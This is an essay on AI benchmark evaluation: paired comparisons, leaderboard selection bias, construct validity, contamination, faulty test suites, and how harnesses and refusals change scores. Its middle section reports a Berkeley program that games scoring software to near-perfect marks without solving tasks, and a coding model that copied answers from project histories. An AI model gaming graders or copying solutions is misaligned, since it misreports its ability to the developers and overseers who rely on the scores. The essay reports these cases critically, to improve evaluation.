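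In Miller's worked example, the gap is 3 points and the two models' chances of success are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5. He assumes there is no answer noise because the evaluator reads each model's chance of success from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. He puts ω² at 1/9, which gives about 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 is a mistake, because each model's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. With that value, about 730 questions would be enough.

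The number of questions needed depends heavily on the assumption about answer noise. If the harness instead records one sampled answer per question, the same example has an answer noise of 1/6 for each model. This makes the variance five times as large and raises the requirement to about 3,600 questions. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and one answer per question, the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect is 12.9 points. Ten answers per question would reduce it to 6.8 points.

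For A and B with the 45–25 split, detecting a true gap of 4 points with 80% power takes about 680 questions, and detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 11,000. The exam has 500, so it would detect a true 4-point lead for A only about two times in three. A significant lead on a short test is also likely to be an overestimate, because smaller observed leads would not have reached significance.

More runs help a comparison much more than they help a single score. Assume again that a third of each model's variance is answer noise. Ten runs would then reduce the error in A's own score only slightly, because most of that error comes from the choice of questions. Pairing removes most of this error from the difference between A and B, so ten runs of both models would cut the standard error of the difference from 1.66 points to about 0.9.

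Wang tested how general this is by making the paired calculation for every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs. In these paired comparisons, answer noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, at an accuracy of 50%, two models treated as separate samples would need to differ by 11 points for a significant result. Pairing alone or averaging over many answers alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

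Wang also found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score. For A that is 1.75 points, so a reader with only the published accuracies could guess an interval of roughly +0.6 to +7.4. Wang's explanation is that models of similar ability get most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, in a proportion that follows from their average score p. Two such models should disagree on a share p(1 − p) of the questions. At 79%, midway between A and B, that is about 83 questions out of 500, so the 45–25 split (70 questions) is closer to the typical case than the 70–50 split (120).

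The rule is useful for a quick check of someone else's announcement, but A's lead is too close to the borderline to judge without the real counts. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the rule doesn't account for grouped questions. It also has exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests where models score near chance and their answers behave more like independent guesses.

### What a clear lead supports

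The 45–25 split is evidence that A beats B on questions like these, with each model in the set-up the evaluator used, but it doesn't show why. Suppose one developer trained both models and credits A's lead to a new training method. Training starts from random numbers, and Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in this random seed. On a benchmark called nq, more of these pairs differed significantly than chance in the questions and answers would produce. A lead can therefore persist on new questions even if the new method didn't contribute to it. To find out whether the method helped, the developer would have to train several models with it and several without it.

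Pairing also corrects only for the questions, which both runs shared. If A could use 30,000 tokens per question and B only 3,000, or if the evaluator spent a week improving A's prompt and an afternoon on B's, the interval would be just as narrow, but part of the difference would come from the budget or the effort rather than from the models. Giving both models the same scaffold does not fully solve this. Epoch AI notes that the choice of scaffold matters most for weaker models, so the gap can look smaller with an elaborate scaffold than with a plain one.

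A paired comparison also can't detect whether a model was trained on the test questions. If A's training data contained 30 of them, some of its 45 solo wins may come from memorization, but the comparison still counts them as wins.

Which model is better depends on how people will use the answers. Wang gives an example in which model A has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, while model B is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so A averages 10% and B averages 50%. But if a program can check the answers, as it can for formal proofs, the user can let each model try many times and keep whatever passes. A will then eventually solve every question, while B will still solve only half. In another example, two models have a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly. With enough runs, this difference would be highly significant,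 but both models would score 100% if the user took a majority vote over many answers.

### Showing that nothing got worse

A company often wants to show that two models do not differ. Suppose the supplier of the tenants' advice line replaces A with a cheaper version, A-lite, which gets 400 of the 500 questions right. A alone is right on 35 questions, and A-lite alone is right on 30. The change is −1.0 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +2.2. The supplier reports "no significant difference", which the company takes to mean that A-lite is no worse. But these results are compatible with a loss of four points. A test with 50 questions would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so this standard would reward the supplier for using a smaller, less informative test.

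Medical researchers have long had the same problem with generic drugs and cheaper treatments, and they handle it by setting a margin, the largest loss they would accept, before the test. If the company sets a margin of 2 points, a non-inferiority test requires the whole interval to lie above −2. A-lite fails because its interval extends to −4.2. An equivalence test also requires the interval to lie below +2. If A and A-lite are equally good and still disagree on 13% of questions, the company needs about 2,550 questions for an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test.

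The company has to set the margin before seeing the interval. Otherwise, it could choose a margin that lets A-lite pass, such as 5 points. The margin should depend on how much wrong answers would harm tenants.

On a large test, a loss can also be statistically significant but small enough to accept. With 10,000 questions and the same rate of disagreement, a loss of 1.0 points would have an interval from −1.7 to −0.3. A-lite would then be significantly worse than A but still within the 2-point margin.

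Kaplan applies this reasoning to changes in a model's behaviour after further training, with equivalence bounds fixed in advance. Kaplan also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be zero, and its spread shows how much apparent change is only noise. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move although two of the seven shifted clearly, so an average can stay within its margin while one behaviour gets worse. Kaplan also used medical advice to train a model that reasons before it answers. The model's answers stayed the same until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful, but with the reasoning switched off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A finding of no regression therefore applies only to the settings tested, and the same limit applies to claims that a model is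 safer than its predecessor.

### Many comparisons and the top of a leaderboard

A leaderboard with ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two significant leads on average. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. McNemar's statistic would then need to exceed about 10.6, well above the 5.7 for A's lead over B. A law firm that had decided beforehand to compare only A and B could use the ordinary threshold. The same exam record is therefore weaker evidence for a reader who searched the leaderboard for the most striking pair. A new model's win is also weaker evidence if it was the only result reported out of twenty tests because the model won it.

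Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate how good a model is, even when nobody tests for significance. Suppose a developer gives the law exam to ten equally good versions of a model and publishes the best result. If the difference between any two versions has a standard error of 1.66 points, as it does for A and B, the published score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, even though each version's score is an unbiased estimate by itself.

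Chatbot Arena gives each AI model a rating by fitting a statistical model to its visitors' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many private variants there and then publish the rating of only the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

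To measure the effect, they secretly submitted the same model twice. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which were rated 1059 and 1097.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejects several of the claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that the ratings of the two copies differ only by noise because their intervals overlap. The conclusion is correct, since the models were identical and chance could easily produce a gap of 17 points, but overlapping intervals are not enough to show it. The intervals of the two different versions also overlap, but their gap of 38 points is slightly more than chance would easily explain if their errors are independent.

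The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

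The bias is proportional to the standard error, so it shrinks as votes accumulate. With standard errors of about 11 points, like those of the two identical copies, the best of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 22 points too high. With several thousand votes per variant, the bias would be much smaller. LMArena's estimate is therefore plausible for a model that has been on the site for some time, but a rating announced at release is more likely to be inflated. LMArena used to announce ratings after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the votes that made a variant look best also counted towards its published rating. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena now plans to mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

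New votes remove the luck from the chosen variant's score, but they don't undo the effect of selection. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. That is true when the chosen variant really is better, but developers are choosing the variant that Arena voters like best. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the Arena's first reply didn't address this point, and he argued that developers who can hide their other scores have a strong incentive to game the system. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not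 carry over to votes by people.

### Whether rankings survive where scores do not

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they carry over from one dataset to another while accuracies don't. The rebuilt ImageNet test set is one example. Hardt adds that models rank much the same on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* concludes from the rebuilt test sets that the statistical case against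 benchmarks and the practical case for them are both correct.

A stable ranking of many models is weaker evidence about the order of two neighbours. Most pairs in a long list are far apart, so overall agreement between rankings can stay high even if close pairs such as A and B often swap places.

Hardt does not extend the optimism to current language models. One of his reasons is that leaderboards now combine many tasks into one ranking, which makes the order sensitive to irrelevant changes. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by how many others they beat, added up over three subjects. A beats B in contract law and property law, and B beats A in tax law, so A leads two wins to one. Then two weak models join. They lose to both A and B in contract and property law, but in tax law they beat A and lose to B. B now leads seven wins to six, although neither model's answers have changed. A paired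 comparison of A and B avoids this problem because it uses only their results.

His other reason is unequal preparation. Developers train language models on large and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so a worse model may score higher because it has had more practice on material like the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, examined this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark as they were, then ranked them again after training every model on practice questions from that benchmark.

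Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Without the extra training, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means that they agreed on which model was better in about 76% of model pairs. With the extra training, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs, and τ increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two maths benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

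This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the conflict between rankings, though perhaps not all of it, since the extra training could also teach every model the answer format. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice, so the result may not apply to the largest models or to long tasks. The method also measures how well models perform after extra training, which is what a firm needs to know if it plans to train a model on its own cases. A tenants' advice line that will use A or B unchanged needs to know how they perform now. For that purpose, an advantage from relevant training still counts, unless the training consisted of the test questions themselves.

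### Releasing the results question by question

Readers outside the laboratories cannot calculate a paired interval if they have only two percentages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should by default publish the questions, test conditions, answers and individual scores along with the average. Every benchmark run already produces these data, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the average. To demonstrate the proposal, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions, all in one format.

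Publishing results for each question is useful for more than comparing two models. Outsiders can use these results to find faulty questions and questions that no longer separate strong models from weak ones, and to look for signs that models saw some questions in training. A rise in the average score from one generation of models to the next could come from better models, leaked questions, or both. Wang could measure so many pairs of models only because some benchmarks release results by question. Wang also asks leaderboards to publish several answers per question so that others can separate answer noise from other noise.

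The two main objections are that published questions may end up in the training data of future models, and that a common format takes work to agree on and maintain. The researchers consider both manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly checked claims. The first objection is easy to meet when comparing models, because a paired interval can be calculated without the text of the questions. It needs only a table with an anonymous number for each question, a 1 or a 0 for each model, and a label for questions that belong to the same group. If the questions are independent and there are only two models, it's enough to report the number of questions that only one model got right, alongside the usual scores. For example, a report could state that A scored 81%, B scored 77%, and only one of them was right on 70 of the 500 questions.

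## Does a high score show that a model has an ability?

A law firm sees that model A scored 81% and concludes that A is good at legal reasoning. This is claim 4, an inference from exam questions to an ability, or construct. Researchers call the support for such an inference construct validity. Written out in full, as Kane recommends, the firm's argument has four premises:

1. The questions require legal reasoning.
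2. A got its right answers by legal reasoning.
3. The questions cover legal reasoning as a whole, not just one corner of it.
4. The scorer gives marks for good legal reasoning and withholds them otherwise.

A model can answer a legal question from memory if its training data contained the answer, even if a student who had never seen the question would need legal reasoning to answer it. So a high score on questions that look like legal reasoning doesn't by itself show that the model can reason about law.

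### What the ability is and how much of it the test covers

Nobody can check whether a benchmark's questions cover an ability until someone defines that ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark designers do this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model then screened out irrelevant papers. Of the remaining 522, 29 expert reviewers kept 445, each with a new or substantially changed benchmark.

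| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is widely agreed (among papers that give one) | 52.2% |
| The items are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| All items come from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Some items do | 27.0% |
| At least some items are a random sample from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
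| The paper reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |

If we multiply the first two figures, we find that only about two in five benchmarks come with a definition that most researchers would accept. The exact percentages are uncertain, though, because when two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It mostly records what the papers report, so a benchmark without a stated definition may still measure the right thing.

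Poor coverage can be hard to notice from a benchmark's name. AIME, a maths competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a test built from them would not predict how well models handle larger numbers. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds test items on a given subject across more than 20 collections of benchmarks. When they changed a search from programming in Python to Go, another language, the number of items fell sharply. A high score for "programming" may therefore mostly reflect ability in Python. Similarly, if 400 of A's 500 law questions were about contracts, its 81% would be weak evidence about housing law.

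Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the ability and test its parts separately, keep unrelated demands such as strict answer formats out of the score, choose items that represent the whole task, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have seen the items, use statistics to compare models, study the models' mistakes, and explain why the test measures the ability. The researchers apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school-maths word problems, and judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They are less convinced that it measures "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

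### Right answers by another route

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test questions or their answers. SWE-bench Verified is exposed to it because its tasks come from public projects. Each task describes a bug, and the model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, varying its prompts over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's model wrote out both when given only a task's identification number.

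In one task from the Django project, the hidden tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning includes a recollection that Django added such a setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. It doesn't estimate how many points this adds to a score, and a model that remembers a fix might have been able to find it without remembering it.

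Multiple-choice questions can also let a model score well without knowing the answers. Batalis (2026) asks readers of *What Did We Actually Measure?* to name the capital of Laos, and then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Someone who could not name it can still choose correctly by ruling out three famous European capitals.

The size of this effect depends on the wrong options. Suppose A's law exam has four options per question. If A knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its score is

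k + (1 − k)/4

If A guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 81% means that it knows about 75% of the answers. If it can always rule out two wrong options before guessing, half of its guesses succeed, and the share it knows falls to 62%. With options as easy as Batalis's, A could get full marks without knowing any of the answers. The firm can't tell these cases apart from the score alone, but it could find out by asking the same questions without the options.

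AI agents can also get a high score in a third way, by exploiting the scoring software. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that did this on eight agent benchmarks. Without solving any tasks, the program scored 100% or nearly that on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, extends the work to ten benchmarks and reports near-perfect scores on nine.

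The Berkeley program was built to cheat, so its results show what the scorers would accept, not how other models got their scores. But ordinary models sometimes take such shortcuts too. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own histories. Without those answers, its score would be about 61%. Such faults can often be repaired. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the team reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. A high score is weak evidence of ability unless someone has repaired the benchmark in this way or checked what the agent did.

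### Tests that mark the wrong answers right, or the right ones wrong

Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and it kept 500. In its 2026 audit, the company returned to 138 of these that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

That figure applies only to the 138 hard cases. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Most of the faults cause the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require specific code details, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, they check for features that the description doesn't ask for. Wang and colleagues summarise the audit as finding tests that incorrect solutions could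 pass, which is the opposite of the main problem OpenAI reported.

Because of these faults, gains near the top of the scale would increasingly reflect how much a model remembers about the projects. If nobody could solve the 82 problems from their descriptions alone, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%, and GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

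OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

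Some of these faults raise scores, because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. This was the main problem in 9.4% of tasks by the engineers' count and 4.1% by the AI-assisted review's. If all the other broken tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above about 75% by the engineers' count or 77% by the review's. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks that the reviewers considered broken for other reasons. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, which takes skill. It may also have found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

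FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems written by experts, had a similar proportion of faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42%. The wiki systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, out of 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, adds that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. The rise makes sense because a model that solves a problem correctly will rarely match a wrong answer in the key. Such errors therefore weaken claims that a model lacks an ability more than claims that it has one.

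### Whether tests of the same ability agree

Even after someone has dealt with leaks, guessing and faulty items, the remaining questions might measure something other than the ability in the test's name. One way to check is to compare the test with other tests. Its scores should agree closely with scores on tests of the same ability and less closely with scores on tests of different abilities, just as two thermometers should agree more closely with each other than with a barometer.

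Psychologists call these two patterns convergent and discriminant evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives an example from maths. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree to some degree, and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities. Diddee and colleagues found that even tests of the same subject can conflict. Some models that ranked at the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked nearly at the bottom on text-completion items about the same religion.

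Desai, Truong and colleagues made both comparisons on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its designers said it measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four on which answer formats had distorted the rankings. On the other 48, results on reasoning tests often agreed as closely with results on knowledge tests as with results on other reasoning tests.

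The researchers checked this using individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, once from a single ability score per model and once from a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores should predict better if the two benchmarks measure different things. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, separate scores improved the AUC by only 0.011 on average, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The improvement was 0.062 when they paired tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, so the method can detect a difference when there is one.

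How closely two tests agreed often depended more on their format than on the concept they tested. Benchmarks in which an AI model grades written answers tended to give similar rankings of the models tested, and a multiple-choice test of refusal agreed better with other multiple-choice tests than with other tests of refusal. When the researchers estimated both effects together, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

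Their clearest example is BBQ, a test for social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model that picks John may be following a stereotype, or it may have misread the text. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, points out in an article by the Italian site TecnoAndroid that the reverse can also happen, because a biased model that detects the trick question will choose the neutral answer and pass. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias test for which companies report a new model's results.

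The statistics alone do not settle what BBQ measures. Bias tests agree poorly with one another, so even a moderate link to reasoning would produce this result. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which might raise scores on many tests at once. But the test items suggest the same explanation as the statistics, and together they make a good case that a high BBQ score is better evidence of careful reading than of a lack of bias.

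However, agreement between tests does not show whether the scores are too high or too low. If leaked questions added ten points to every model's score on every test, the correlations between tests would not change.

### General ability and the meaning of "reasoning"

A defender of benchmarks could use the same results to argue the opposite. If tests with different labels rank models in much the same order, a model's scores on some tests predict its rank on others, including tests not yet written. The stable rankings between ImageNet and ImageNot support this, as does the closer agreement that Zhang and colleagues found after giving every model the same practice. Desai and colleagues could predict hidden answers almost as well from one ability score per model as from two. On this view, it hardly matters whether "reasoning" is the right word for what the tests have in common, as long as the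 scores remain useful for choosing a model.

This is a good defence of the claim that A is a strong model in general, but the firm concluded that A is good at legal reasoning. If tests of reasoning and knowledge both measure one common factor, they can't show that A is good at reasoning in particular. The factor may also apply only to the kinds of tests that produced it. Desai and colleagues used only tasks with a single exchange, and their results on format give reason to doubt that the same ranking would hold for drafting a forty-page brief. Stanford HAI, a research institute, warns in a policy brief that people treat benchmark performance as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without sufficient evidence.

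*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes a way to decide what would count as reasoning. The idea comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that a term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of testable relations that connects the ability to specific tasks and to other abilities.

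Psychologists already have a network of this kind for people, called Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. In it, reasoning is made up of tasks such as continuing a number sequence, drawing a conclusion from premises and planning several steps ahead. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning is also independent of emotional intelligence in the network. A benchmark designer would first write down such expectations, then build and check a separate test for each task. The designer would then combine the results into a reasoning score and see whether the scores of many models follow the expected pattern.

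If test scores don't fit the theory, either the tests or the theory must be wrong. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would be a mismatch of this kind. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still less mature than psychological testing. The results from Desai and colleagues are also a problem for current reasoning benchmarks by this standard. The theory includes a general factor, so different abilities should correlate, but reasoning tests should still correlate more strongly with one another than with knowledge tests.

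Freiesleben prefers this approach to the two views of validity described earlier. One view requires a construct to exist and cause the scores, so its defenders would need to find something like reasoning inside a language model. Research on the inner workings of models has so far mostly identified mechanisms for much narrower behaviour. Messick and Kane's approach avoids that problem but gives little guidance on what reasoning is.

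One objection is that a theory about people may not fit language models. Freiesleben accepts this but would still start from the human theory, because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intend. Denny Borsboom, a proponent of the causal view, also objects that correlations are never enough. Freiesleben replies that if a real ability caused the scores, the expected correlations would follow, so their absence would at least count against a model's supposed ability.

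Whether that reply works depends on when researchers commit to the network. Freiesleben allows them to revise it when theory and data conflict, which is reasonable in a new field. But if they could revise it after every disappointing result, no result would count against the claim that models reason. Researchers therefore need to write down the expected relations before they see the scores, just as they set the margin in a non-inferiority test in advance.

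### What a GPQA score supports

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and developers have listed scores on GPQA Diamond under the heading "graduate-level reasoning". Suppose a model gets 178 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond right, or about 90%.

"Graduate-level" describes how difficult the questions are for people. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote them, each with four options, and a student would usually need specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning to answer one. A model might take the same steps, but it might also rule out implausible options or recall a similar problem with its solution. The questions have been public since 2023, so they might also have been in its training data. The scorer checks only the chosen option, so a correct answer gets the same credit however the model reached it.

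| Wording | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It chose the right option for 90% of these questions in this harness | None beyond an accurate record of the run |
| It would choose the right option for about 85% to 93% of similar questions | New, unpublished questions written in the same way |
| It can answer hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Similar results without the options, on questions that cover the three subjects |
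| It can reason its way through such questions | Similar results after experts change the details, so that a remembered answer would be wrong |
| It has graduate-level reasoning | Good results on reasoning tasks outside science, and scores across many abilities that fit a theory of reasoning stated in advance |

The range in the second row comes from Wilson's method and accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. The model's written reasoning could add some support for the fourth row, but the altered questions are better evidence because written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer.

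From the score alone, we can say only that the model correctly answers about 90% of hard multiple-choice questions in three sciences, provided that it had not already seen them. That is enough to suggest that a chemistry company test the model further, but it doesn't show that the model can help when an experiment fails. Batalis makes this point about a test much closer to laboratory work, in which models look for errors added to published protocols. Even a high score on that test is not direct evidence that a model can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment. If the company wants that kind of help, it can test the model on records of its own failed experiments whose causes it already knows.

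## Does a low score show that a model cannot do something?

Developers often base safety arguments on the negative form of claim 4. They report that a model did badly on tests of a dangerous skill, such as working with viruses or breaking into computers, and conclude that it lacks the skill and needs no special safeguards. Showing that a model lacks a skill takes far more evidence than showing that it has one.

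A model that solves a task without a leaked answer or a loophole in the scorer was able to do it in that set-up, even if it fails later. Saying that a model cannot do the task means that it would fail in every set-up a user might realistically try, and evaluators try only a few. Suppose A had scored 20% on the law exam instead of 81%. A might know little law, but the harness might also have cut its answers short, A might have declined questions that looked like requests for legal advice, or the answer key might have been wrong. The record would show the same zeros in each case.

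Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It can change a score by more than the difference in scores between two generations of models.

### 17.5% and 98% from the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal by experiment. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise when its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten a Pokémon game, scored only 7.8%.

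The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

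OpenAI was testing its own model on public games, so this result alone might not convince a sceptic. But ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later made a similar comparison on its semi-private games with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

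| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day, but they differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. Changing the harness raises the score by 36 points at max effort and by 80 points at low effort. The better result at max effort also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

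According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra still leads by 62.7% to 7.8%.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers through the same plain interface, which it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with. The harness is a reasonable way to rank models but a poor way to find out what Astra can't do, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products.

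One objection is that an elaborate enough harness does the task for the model. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a set-up where it could write and run its own code, and cautions that those results measure the model and its tools together. That distinction matters for claims about the model alone, but it makes little difference to claims about danger as long as a user could combine the two.

### Attempts, refusals and hours

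The number of attempts can matter as much as the harness. Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability at the time, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. If a model's chance of success on each independent attempt is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

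With p = 0.15, eight attempts give 73%. DeepMind's score need not be a chance of success, so this is only an illustration.

Extra attempts help most when the user can tell which one worked, as with formal proofs and usually with attacks. A tenant who gets eight different answers about an eviction notice can't easily tell which is right.

Anthropic's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's tests on a subset of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had earlier reported 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset, so the difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Weaker elicitation by Anthropic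 is a plausible explanation for its lower score, but these results are not enough to confirm it.

Refusals also lower scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on testing and safeguards released with the model, includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Astra scored 63.33%, well below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive replies as correct, the score rose to 90.00%.

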